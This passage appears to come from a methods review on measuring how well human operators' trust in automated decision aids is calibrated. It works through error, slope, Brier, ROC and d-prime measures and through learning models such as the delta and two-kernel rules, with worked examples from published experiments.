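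Each operator could also supply the conversion from trust ratings to percentages. Before the task, a researcher could describe an aid that is right 80% of the time and ask how much the operator would trust it. If the operator answers 5, a 5 counts as 80% for that operator. This assumes that people rate an aid they have only read about the same way they would rate one they have used, which is doubtful.

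Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales. In their planned experiment, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand over anything from 0% to 100% of the work to an automated agent, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The game pauses every 20 pieces so that people can rate how much they trust the agent. The share of work handed over has a true zero, but trust probably doesn't, so a ratio of trust to capability is harder to interpret. It is also unclear whether the share of work should match the agent's capability. With a decision aid it often shouldn't, because the best policy can be to accept every recommendation even when the aid is only 80% reliable.

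A probability forecast avoids part of the problem, because it has the same unit as reliability and a difference of 10 points has a clear meaning. The researcher still has to assume that the operator uses probabilities consistently, but some people may say "50%" to mean they have no idea.

Even with forecasts, researchers have to decide whether to compare them with the aid's programmed reliability or its observed reliability. If each label has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the share of correct labels will differ from 80% by 10 points or more in about four out of ten blocks of 20 vessels. An operator who sees 14 correct labels out of 20 and forecasts 70% has judged the evidence well, but will seem to undertrust the aid if the researcher uses the programmed figure. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of correct labels in each block.

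The type of error also matters. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, varied the reliability of automated driving (50%, 75% or 100%) and whether its errors were false alarms or misses. If people trust two equally reliable systems differently because one misses hazards and the other raises false alarms, at least some of that difference will look like poor calibration, even though it may be a sensible reaction to the type of error.

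### Signed error, absolute error and slope

Suppose three operators each work through five blocks of vessels, and the aid's reliability is 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% in successive blocks. After each block, they rate their trust from 0 to 100. We assume these ratings are on the same scale as reliability.

| | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | Signed error | Mean absolute error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
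| Operator A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Operator B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Operator C | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 |

The signed error is the average of trust minus reliability. It is positive when the operator overtrusts the aid on average and negative when the operator undertrusts it. A signed error near zero is weak evidence of good calibration, because overtrust and undertrust can cancel out. For example, Operator A overtrusts the aid by 20 and 10 points in the first two blocks and undertrusts it by 10 and 20 points in the last two, so the signed error is 0.

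The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. For operator A, the gaps are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, which average 12. Because positive and negative gaps can't cancel each other out, this is usually the better single measure of calibration, but it doesn't distinguish overtrust from undertrust.

The slope measures resolution in Lee and See's sense because it is how many points trust rises, on average, for each point that reliability rises. Researchers calculate it with an ordinary regression of trust on reliability. For each block, they subtract average reliability from the block's reliability and average trust from its trust, then multiply the two differences. They add up these products and divide by the sum of the squared reliability differences. For operator C, the products are 200, 50, 0, 50 and 200, which add up to 500, and the squared differences add up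 to 1,000, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means that trust changes as much as reliability does, and a slope above 1 means that the operator overreacts to changes in reliability.

Which of these operators is best calibrated depends on the measure. C has the smallest absolute error. B's ratings change by exactly as much as the aid's reliability does, so adding 10 points to every rating would make them match it. On signed error alone, A looks as good as C, even though A's ratings don't respond to changes in reliability.

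The three problems of wrong level, wrong slope and inconsistency combine neatly if researchers square the gaps before averaging them:

mean squared error = (signed error)² + (slope − 1)² × variance of reliability + scatter

Here, scatter is the variance of the ratings around the operator's own best-fitting line. The variance of reliability over the five blocks is 200. A's mean squared error of 200 and C's of 50 therefore come entirely from the slope, while B's of 100 comes entirely from the level.

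None of these three operators has any scatter. A fourth operator, D, might rate the five blocks 50, 80, 70, 100 and 90. D's slope is 1 and absolute error is 10, the same as B's, and the signed error is only −2. But D trusts the aid more at 70% reliability than at 80%, and more at 90% than at 100%. D's mean squared error is 100, of which 96 comes from scatter that no fixed correction to the ratings would remove.

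Researchers sometimes report the correlation between trust and reliability instead of the slope. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so B and C both have a correlation of 1 even though C reacts only half as strongly to changes as B does. D's correlation is 0.82, and A's is undefined because A's ratings never vary. An advantage of the correlation is that trust and reliability don't need a common unit, whereas a slope on a seven-point scale is in trust points per percentage point and can't be compared with 1.

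Averages over people can mislead in the same way as averages over blocks. If half the operators rate an 80% reliable aid at 60 and the other half rate it at 100, the group average matches the aid's reliability, although nobody is well calibrated. It is safer to calculate the absolute error and slope for each person and then average them.

### Why people's slopes differ

Yu and colleagues (2019) studied how people come to trust a simple decision support system. People's trust differed at first but approximated the system's accuracy after a series of interactions. They could also tell more accurate systems from less accurate ones, and their trust increased with systems that were more than 70% accurate and decreased with those below 70%. On average, people in experiments like this aren't like operator A, but individuals may differ widely.

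Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, asked 225 participants to search for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with the help of a decision aid whose reliability varied. They measured how trustworthy each participant expected automation to be, how much they trusted the aid, and how reliable they thought it was. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it rose or fell.

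What people blame for an aid's errors seems to explain why those who think well of automation trusted the aid less when it got worse. In *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, a thesis that used the same task with 176 participants, Pop (2013) found that the more sensitive participants attributed errors to the situation rather than the aid. In the 2015 paper, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants believed caused the errors. This is stronger evidence because the researchers could influence how participants explained the errors but couldn't assign their expectations of automation.

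Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso suggest that blaming outside factors for errors helps people understand where automation is more and less reliable. Someone who blames a missed weapon on a cluttered bag, for example, has a reason to expect more misses in cluttered bags and fewer in tidy ones, whereas someone who concludes that the aid is bad has learned less about when to trust it. Blaming outside factors could presumably also do harm if the errors really come from a defect in the aid.

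A person whose trust is more sensitive to changes in reliability doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap between trust and reliability. Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 70%. One person's trust drops from 95 to 80, and another's drops from 80 to 75. The first person's slope is 0.75 and the second's is 0.25, but the mean absolute error is 7.5 points for both. The finding that people with high expectations are "better at calibrating" is therefore mainly about resolution between levels of reliability, and their trust may or may not also be closer to the right level.

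*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) separately examines the sensitivity and the calibration of people's estimates of a decision support system's reliability. The study varies how much exposure people have to the system and how noticeable its errors are.

After little exposure, even a careful operator can misjudge an aid's reliability by a wide margin. After ten labels from an 80% reliable aid, there is about a one in nine chance that the operator has seen no errors. An estimate of 100% would then be too high, but more because of the small sample than the operator's judgement. A researcher who found large calibration errors after ten trials and small ones after 200 therefore couldn't conclude that people had become better at judging reliability.

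How noticeable an aid's errors are can affect both the signed error and the slope of an operator's estimates. Suppose an operator notices only half of the errors but otherwise keeps a perfect count. An aid that is 60% reliable will seem 80% reliable, one that is 80% reliable will seem 90% reliable, and a perfect aid will seem perfect. Over the five blocks in the table, the operator's estimates would have a signed error of +10 and a slope of 0.5. If the errors were instead so striking that the operator counted each one twice, the signed error would be −20 and the slope would be 2. Overestimation and poor sensitivity in the same study may therefore have a single cause.

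### Resolution across single recommendations

To measure how well trust separates correct labels from wrong ones, researchers need operators to estimate the probability that each label is correct, after seeing the label but before learning whether it was right. They then need a score that reflects both how closely these estimates match how often the labels are correct and how well they separate correct labels from wrong ones.

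The Brier score is the usual choice. Each outcome counts as 1 if the label was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

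To calculate the parts, researchers group the labels that received the same forecast. The calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and the share of its labels that were correct. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of correct labels and the overall share. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the overall share of correct labels multiplied by the share of wrong ones, so it depends only on the aid. Murphy called the calibration error "reliability", a term best avoided here because it is unrelated to the automation's reliability.

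Suppose the aid gives ten labels, of which eight are correct. The uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Operator E forecasts 0.8 for every label, so there is only one group. The forecast equals the group's share of correct labels, so the calibration error is 0. That share is also the overall share, so the resolution is 0 and the Brier score is 0.16.

Operator F forecasts 1.0 for five labels, all of which are correct, and 0.6 for the other five, of which three are correct. The forecasts match the frequencies in both groups, so the calibration error is again 0. The share of correct labels in each group differs by 0.2 from the overall share of 0.8, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12. Both operators are perfectly calibrated, and F scores better only because F can partly tell which labels are doubtful.

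Operator G divides the labels into the same two groups as F but forecasts 0.9 and 0.3. Resolution is still 0.04, because it depends on how G sorts the labels and not on the forecasts themselves. The calibration error is 0.05, the average of 0.1² and 0.3², which makes the Brier score 0.17. This is slightly worse than the score of E, who can't tell good labels from bad ones. A researcher who reported only the total score might conclude that G needs help recognising bad labels, when G only needs to be less pessimistic about the doubtful ones.

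The decomposition can be badly misleading when operators give their forecasts on a slider. If an operator gives ten different forecasts for ten labels, each group contains one label, and its share of correct labels is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, its highest possible value, even if the operator moved the slider at random. Researchers can avoid this by collecting many forecasts and grouping similar ones, such as all those between 0.7 and 0.8. The three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and the result depends somewhat on where the researchers set the boundaries between groups.

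### ROC curves and d-prime

The Brier score requires forecasts. Researchers who have only trust ratings can still measure how well the ratings separate correct recommendations from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If an operator accepted every recommendation they trusted above some threshold, they would accept some share of the correct recommendations and some share of the wrong ones. The curve plots the first share against the second for every possible threshold.

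The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Eight of operator F's ten labels are correct and two are wrong, which makes 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong label. F rated the correct label higher in ten pairs and gave both labels the same rating in the other six, so the area is (10 + 3) / 16, or 0.81. Operator G has the same area. Operator E rated every label the same, so E's area is 0.5, which is what guessing would produce.

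The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so a 5 out of 7 doesn't have to mean any particular percentage, as long as the operator gives higher ratings to the labels they trust more. But the area can't reveal overtrust or undertrust. Researchers also need to calculate it separately for each person, because one person's 5 may be another's 3, and mixing their ratings would make both look worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. When the aid is highly reliable, there are few errors to calculate the area from. If only two labels are wrong, a careless rating of one of them can change the area a lot.

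A simpler approach is to compare average trust after correct and wrong recommendations. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues asked 74 participants to view 160 images, half of them cropped and blurred, with an AI system that labelled each one. Trust depended mainly on whether the label was correct, though image quality and differences between participants also influenced it. The gap in average trust partly reflects how people use the scale. Someone who rates correct labels 90 and wrong ones 50 may be no better at telling them apart than someone who rates them 70 and 60.

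Many experiments record only whether people accept or reject each recommendation. Researchers can then calculate d-prime, written d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily they say yes. In this setting, saying yes means accepting a recommendation. A "hit" is accepting a correct recommendation, and a "false alarm" is accepting a wrong one (confusingly, since an aid that warns of threats can also raise false alarms of its own). The calculation converts both rates into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and subtracts one from the other:

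d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate. Suppose two operators use the same 80% reliable aid, and one is much more willing to accept its recommendations.

| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient operator | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | 82% |
| Strict operator | 69% | 22% | 1.3 | 71% |

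The two operators distinguish correct labels from wrong ones equally well but differ in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject. Researchers often measure this bias by averaging the two z-scores and reversing the sign, which gives about −0.6 for the lenient operator and +0.1 for the strict one.

The last column gives the percentage of each operator's decisions that were appropriate, meaning that the operator accepted a correct label or rejected a wrong one. It mixes response bias with discrimination, so the lenient operator looks better. If the aid were right only 40% of the time and neither operator changed their behaviour, 74% of the strict operator's decisions would be appropriate, compared with 66% of the lenient operator's. The order would reverse even though neither operator had become better or worse at spotting bad labels.

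The raw acceptance rate has the same problem, but worse. Murphy's resolution and the area under the curve don't have it, because adding 10 points to every rating leaves both unchanged (unless ratings reach the top of the scale). d′ is independent of the operator's overall tendency to accept recommendations only if the operator's feelings about correct and wrong recommendations are each normally distributed, with the same spread. This is often roughly true, but researchers can't check it if they have only one acceptance decision per recommendation.

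Reporting the two rates separately is also useful because a single accuracy score doesn't show which one changed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in *Human Factors*, compares two levels of transparency, meaning how much of the basis for its advice the aid shows. People accepted 94% of correct advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, but there was no overall difference in how often they rejected wrong advice.

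### What studies call calibration

Researchers use "calibration" to mean different quantities. In their review of methods for calibrating trust, Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe trust as calibrated when the trustworthiness people perceive in a system matches its actual trustworthiness. Miscalibration in this sense is the gap between a rating and a capability, as in the example with five blocks.

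Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, use d′ instead. They propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which defines trust as a person's confidence in their ability to predict the automation's errors. On this view, someone with well-calibrated trust knows when the automation will fail, so it makes sense to measure calibration by how accurately they accept and reject its advice.

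Carter and colleagues analysed data from 93 undergraduates, who each looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified 96 ships by type and heading. An aid called SAM gave advice on each ship, and it was right on 48 of them. Participants could accept the advice or give their own answer, and they learned at once whether they had been right. One group heard SAM speak in a monotone. A second heard its intonation rise and fall at random. For the third, the intonation fell when the advice was right and rose on whichever part was wrong, and the researchers trained this group to hear the difference.

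The average d′ was 4.54 with the meaningful intonation, 2.16 with the random one and 2.06 with the monotone. Someone with no response bias and a d′ of 4.54 would accept about 99% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice. With a d′ of 2.06, they would accept about 85% of correct advice and 15% of wrong advice. Giving SAM a humanlike face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

The size of the effect isn't surprising, because the meaningful intonation identified every error. But participants in the other groups could in principle also have predicted every error, using only the weather and the ship's distance. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was right about two thirds of the near ships and one third of the far ones. Every combination of weather and distance was equally common, so in haze SAM must have been right about all the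 near ships and wrong about all the far ones. The researchers had even told participants that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range.

Someone who accepted all of SAM's advice in clear weather, none in fog and a random half in haze would have a d′ of about 1.9, close to what these two groups achieved. They may have reached that level in other ways, but they clearly didn't discover the whole rule. With the meaningful intonation, d′ rose from 3.16 in the first 16 trials to 3.85 in the last 16. The group with the random intonation hardly improved, and the evidence for improvement in the monotone group was negligible. (The average of 4.54 is higher than both of these block averages, presumably because the method of calculation differed. With only about eight correct and eight wrong recommendations in a block, many participants will have accepted all or none of one kind, and d′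 is then infinite unless researchers adjust the rates.)

A more basic limitation of this d′ as a measure of trust is that it combines knowledge of the aid with skill at the task. Participants could see the ships, so someone who identified every ship correctly could accept all of SAM's correct advice and reject all its wrong advice just by checking whether SAM agreed, without forming any opinion of SAM. Asking for a forecast before the ship appears would help to separate knowledge of the aid from skill at the task, as would measuring how well each participant classifies ships alone.

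Self-reported trust and d′ also appear to measure different things. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire at the end, and across the whole sample their scores had a correlation of 0.36 with d′, partly because the group with the meaningful intonation scored higher on both. The correlation was 0.22 in the monotone group and almost exactly 0 in the group with the random intonation. Carter and colleagues report 0.57 for the meaningful group. They give the same figure, with the same statistical support to two decimal places, for that group's correlation between d′ and confidence in the advice, so one of the two may be a copying error.

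The two definitions of calibration could lead to opposite conclusions in this experiment. SAM was right half the time in every group, and the group with the meaningful intonation trusted it most. Researchers who compared trust only with the 50% figure might count this higher trust as overtrust, but the group was by far the best at deciding when to accept the advice. An aid that is often wrong but always signals its errors deserves more trust than one that is wrong without warning.

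Another approach is to ask people whether their own trust is appropriate. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea. Each chose a system they had used and judged whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could tell when to trust it. Rehman calls this trust calibration but warns that it may differ from actual calibration, since the survey did not measure how well the systems performed.

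People who trusted their chosen system more also tended to say that their trust was well matched to it (standardised coefficient 0.63). Under the gap definition, there is no reason to expect higher trust to be better matched, because the match depends on how good the system is. This result would be expected if people generally think their own opinions are correct. Someone who badly overtrusts a system will usually believe that it deserves their trust, or they would trust it less. Self-assessed calibration may still be worth studying as a possible influence on reliance, but it can't replace comparing trust with the system's performance.

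Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, write that research on automated driving more often assesses calibration than measures it objectively. They think assessment offers more insight into how, why and when people use automation. In one of their examples, a driver gets ready to take over just when they expect the car to ask them to. This is probably good calibration, and it can be recognised without a trust rating. Without numbers, however, it is hard to say whether one driver is better calibrated than another, or by how much.

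Walker and colleagues also point out that trust can be well calibrated in some situations and poorly calibrated in others. If a participant with the periscope had trusted SAM at 50 out of 100 for every ship, the signed error over the whole task would have been 0. But trust would have been 50 points too low in clear weather, when SAM was always right, and 50 points too high in fog, when it was always wrong.

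## How does trust change from one trial to the next?

Researchers can use trust ratings collected after every trial to look for the rule people follow when they learn about an aid, and to ask whether that rule would ever lead to well-calibrated trust. A calibration score doesn't show how an operator arrived at a given level of trust.

### How far one success or failure moves trust

In 1992, Lee and Moray asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and to rate their trust after each one. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. They fitted an equation in which trust depends on trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. Because there were only two faults, it is hard to tell whether they lowered trust so much because they were failures or because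 they were rare.

The aid in Yang, Schemanske and Searle's memory experiment failed far more often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so participants in the 70% group saw 12 failures in 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about famous people, which kept the memory test from being too easy. Each trial offered two pictures, so when participants learned whether their final choice was right, they could also work out whether the aid had been right.

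Subtracting each trust rating from the next gives 39 adjustments per person. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average adjustments were:

| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
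| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(The other two combinations hardly ever occurred, because people almost never changed their answer when the aid agreed with it.)

To compare failures with successes fairly, Yang and colleagues matched trials in which the participant's own two choices were the same. When both choices were right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. When both were wrong, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a correct one raised it by 1.6. Failures had about 2.6 to 3.1 times the effect of successes, even though they were not rare.

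A learner with no bias against the aid would also show much of this pattern. Suppose someone's trust is 70, and it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 100 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. A failure would then change trust 2.3 times as much as a success, because 70 is further from 0 than from 100. Participants' trust averaged 71 after the last trial, so most of the difference between failures and successes could come from failures being more surprising, and little of it from bias. A better test would compare adjustments made when trust is near 50, where an unbiased learner would react equally to both.

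### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by how it turned out. In this experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant gave up a right answer because of it, but only by 3.7 if the participant kept the right answer, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. After correct recommendations, whether the participant's final answer was right made no significant difference to trust. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid less credit than it deserves when it helps them correct a mistake.

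Surprise could also explain the larger drop. Participants decided for themselves whether to follow each recommendation, and those who kept their own answer presumably doubted the aid already, so they had less reason to be surprised when it was wrong. Researchers could separate surprise from outcome bias by asking participants, before the feedback, how likely the recommendation is to be correct.

The contrast effect is a change in a judgement caused by something the person has just seen or sees at the same time. Here, people seem to compare the aid with themselves. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first chosen wrongly and by 1.2 points when the participant had first chosen correctly. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant had first chosen correctly and by 4.2 points when both had been wrong, but the difference between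 these two drops was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

Yang and colleagues consider both effects irrational. This seems too harsh for the contrast effect, because some pairs of pictures are harder than others. A participant who gets a pair wrong has some evidence that it was hard, and an aid's success on a hard pair is better evidence of its ability than success on an easy one. The effect also suggests that trust and self-confidence develop together, although researchers often treat them as independent.

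### Three regularities

The size of the trust adjustments did not differ significantly between the three reliability groups, but final trust did, averaging 57, 74 and 82 for the 70%, 80% and 90% reliable aids. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability affects trust cumulatively, because a less reliable aid produces more of the large drops in trust.

Equal steps can't fully explain the result. Over 40 trials, the 90% reliable aid has eight more successes and eight fewer failures than the 70% reliable one. If each success adds about 1.5 points and each failure removes about 4.3, the two groups should end about 46 points apart, but the actual gap was 25. The steps probably became smaller as trust approached a level appropriate for the aid. With 75 people divided among three groups, the experiment may have been too small to detect the change in step size.

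Smaller steps would fit one of the three regularities in which Yang and colleagues summarise research on trust dynamics:

- **Continuity.** Trust after a trial depends strongly on trust before it, so someone who rates the aid at 75 is much more likely to move to 71 than to 20.
- **A stronger effect of failures.** A failure usually lowers trust by more than a success raises it. The researchers call this negativity bias.
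- **Stabilisation.** The average person's trust settles down over repeated interactions with the same automation.

These regularities describe people on average, and some individuals show none of them.

### Learning by counting

The simplest way to learn how reliable an aid is would be to count its successes and failures. Bayesian updating of a beta distribution does this while also allowing for what the person believed at the start. A beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each reliability between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and they work like counts of successes and failures. The best estimate of reliability is the mean of the curve:

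estimate = α / (α + β)

Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. Suppose the radar operator starts with α = 7.5 and β = 2.5. The operator expects the vessel aid to be right 75% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten labels. One wrong label lowers the estimate to 7.5 / 11, or 0.68. A second lowers it to 7.5 / 12, or 0.63, and a correct label then raises it to 8.5 / 13, or 0.65.

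Each new label changes the estimate less as evidence builds up. If the counts already added up to 100, a failure would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. The order of events does not affect the estimate, so two failures and a success lead to 0.65 in any order.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapt this method to trust ratings. In their version, a success adds a weight w<sub>s</sub> to α and a failure adds a weight w<sub>f</sub> to β, and both weights differ from person to person. When they fitted the model to 39 people, w<sub>f</sub> was generally larger, so failures counted for more. If the aid's reliability r stays constant, trust in this model eventually settles at:

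long-run trust = r × w<sub>s</sub> / (r × w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) × w<sub>f</sub>)

The formula implies that a person's trust can settle at a level that doesn't match the aid's reliability. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures. Someone with these weights would settle at a trust of 0.62 in an aid that is 80% reliable, and 0.78 in one that is 90% reliable. More experience would make the person's trust more stable but no closer to the aid's reliability. Long-run trust equals reliability only if the two weights are equal (assuming, as before, that trust of 0.8 corresponds to 80% correct).

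### Learning from surprise

Counting works badly when an aid's reliability changes, because old evidence counts as much as new evidence. Suppose the operator with the 7.5 and 2.5 prior has seen 90 labels, 80% of them correct, and the aid's reliability then falls to 50%. After 20 more labels, half of them wrong, the estimate has dropped only from 0.80 to 0.75.

The delta rule avoids this problem by giving recent events more weight. The name comes from the difference, or delta, between what happened and what the person expected:

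new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the learning rate is between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an operator whose expectation is 0.75 lowers it to 0.675 after a failure but raises it to only 0.775 after a success. This operator is the unbiased learner from the discussion of Yang and colleagues' results, and reacts more to failures only because they expect successes.

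With each later trial, an event's influence on the estimate shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, that influence halves after about seven trials. If reliability fell from 80% to 50%, an operator with this learning rate would estimate it at about 54% after 20 labels. The disadvantage is that the estimate never fully settles, because the operator keeps reacting to each label as strongly as on the first day, even if the aid's reliability never changes. A higher learning rate helps people notice change sooner but makes their estimates fluctuate more.

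The two-kernel delta rule combines both. The learner keeps a slow estimate and a fast estimate, which start from the same value and follow the delta rule with different learning rates. Normally the learner reports the slow estimate. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the aid has probably changed, so the learner reports the fast estimate until they are closer again.

Suppose the operator starts at 0.75, with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.38 and a threshold of 0.35. The aid gives two wrong labels and then a correct one.

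| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Two-kernel report | Counting, from (7.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After a failure | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| After a second failure | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| After a success | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The first failure hardly affects reported trust. The second pushes the gap between the estimates past the threshold, and reported trust drops from 0.73 to 0.29. A single success then narrows the gap enough for reported trust to return to 0.71. An operator who based trust on a count of successes and failures would never show such a sudden drop or recovery.

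This rule also treats successes and failures differently without any built-in bias. When the slow estimate is 0.75, the fast one can exceed it by at most 0.25, so no run of successes can reach the threshold, but two failures are enough. An operator who started at 0.58 with the same learning rates would need three failures in a row, so higher expectations collapse sooner.

### Forecasts from 240 students

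To find out which rule people follow, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) first reported two of them, in which reliability switched back and forth or dropped temporarily, in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. The worked example uses the average learning rates and threshold that Strickland and colleagues estimated for one of the groups, but that group's average starting estimate was 0.58, not the 0.75 used in the example.

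The experiments had 260 undergraduates from the University of Western Australia. Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 who did not seem to engage with the ratings, for example because they left more than half of them at the default. The participants classified vessels into six types using a set of rules. For each vessel, they gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. Finally, they learned the correct answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

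Participants did not know when the aid's reliability would change, though those in the third experiment had read that it had been 90% reliable in the past. The table shows the aid's reliability over successive runs of 40 vessels and, for two of the models, the percentage of participants whose forecasts fitted that model best.

| Experiment and condition | Reliability (%) | Two-kernel rule | No learning |
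|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high at first | 90, 75, 75 | 42% | 21% |
| 1, low at first | 60, 75, 75 | 37% | 30% |
| 2, constant | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 26% | 13% |
| 2, starting high | 95, 55, 95, 55 | 37% | 7% |
| 2, starting low | 55, 95, 55, 95 | 22% | 17% |
| 3, large drop | 90, 30, 90, 90 | 17% | 4% |
| 3, medium drop | 90, 50, 90, 90 | 48% | 26% |
| 3, small drop | 90, 70, 90, 90 | 21% | 47% |

Average forecasts moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind and never fully reached it. A slow learning rate of 0.03 would produce such a lag, because it closes only about 70% of a gap over 40 vessels. The slider may also have contributed. It reset to 50 before every forecast, and if this pulled answers towards the middle, people would seem to fall short of 90% reliability even after they had learned it.

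Forecasts also showed a strong recency effect, meaning that they depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong. This was a mistake in these experiments because Hutchinson and colleagues had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten vessels, so after an error the next recommendation was slightly more likely to be correct. Outside the laboratory, the same habit may be sensible because failures often cluster. An operator whose aid has just mislabelled a vessel in fog has good reason to expect more errors while the fog lasts.

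### Which rule fits best

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning models, and an eighth that assumed no learning, to each participant's forecasts. They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty matters because the two-kernel rule has four parameters (not counting random noise), and a model with more parameters can fit almost any data more closely.

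The two-kernel rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions when scores were summed across participants. The exception was the condition in which reliability started low and kept switching, but the rule ranked first there too when one participant with unusual answers was excluded.

A single delta rule matched people's forecasts fairly well, but it needed a high learning rate to react as strongly as they did to the latest recommendation. At that rate, it no longer fitted their slower adjustment to the aid's general reliability. The counting model did badly because it weights all past events equally, so it can't produce a recency effect. It best described at most 9% of participants in any condition.

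The two-kernel rule summarizes the groups well but is an unreliable guide to any one participant. In total, 83% of participants had one model that fitted them clearly better than the others, and the percentages in the table refer to these people. The two-kernel rule was not the best model for a majority of them in any condition. Some were best described by the single delta rule, and others by models in which a person recalls one past experience, usually a recent one, and bases the whole forecast on it.

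Another group seemed to follow the "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" rule, which is to keep an estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong, then change it in one step. In the condition that started high and kept switching, this rule and the two-kernel rule each described 37% of people. How often researchers find this pattern may depend on how the slider works. In the earlier experiments that supported the rule, the slider stayed at the person's last answer, which discourages small corrections.

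When the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70%, nearly half of the participants' forecasts were best described by a model in which people learn nothing and their forecasts vary randomly around a fixed value. When reliability dropped to 30%, this was true of only 4% of participants. Some of the participants who fitted this model may not have been trying, but the difference also suggests that people don't bother to revise their forecasts, or revise them too little for the models to detect, unless the aid gets obviously worse.

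Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, propose that people need no special rule for learning about automation, because ordinary memory is enough. In their model, a person stores each experience as a combination of the situation, the choice made and the result. When a similar situation comes up, the person blends the results of the experiences that are easiest to recall. Leaving out random noise, how easily a memory comes to mind is:

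activation = log of the sum of t<sup>−d</sup> over all past occurrences

Here, t is the time since each occurrence and d is the rate of decay, so frequent and recent experiences have the most influence. If d is 0.5, an experience four times as old contributes half as much, so old memories fade more slowly than under a delta rule with a high learning rate. In a visual search task, people could choose between an instant cue that was right 70% of the time and a perfect one that took five seconds to appear. The model's internal estimate of an aid's reliability came close to people's ratings.

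### Forecasts are only part of trust

Strickland and colleagues collected forecasts of reliability, which they treat as only one component of trust. The two-kernel rule may therefore describe what people expect next better than how much they trust the automation.

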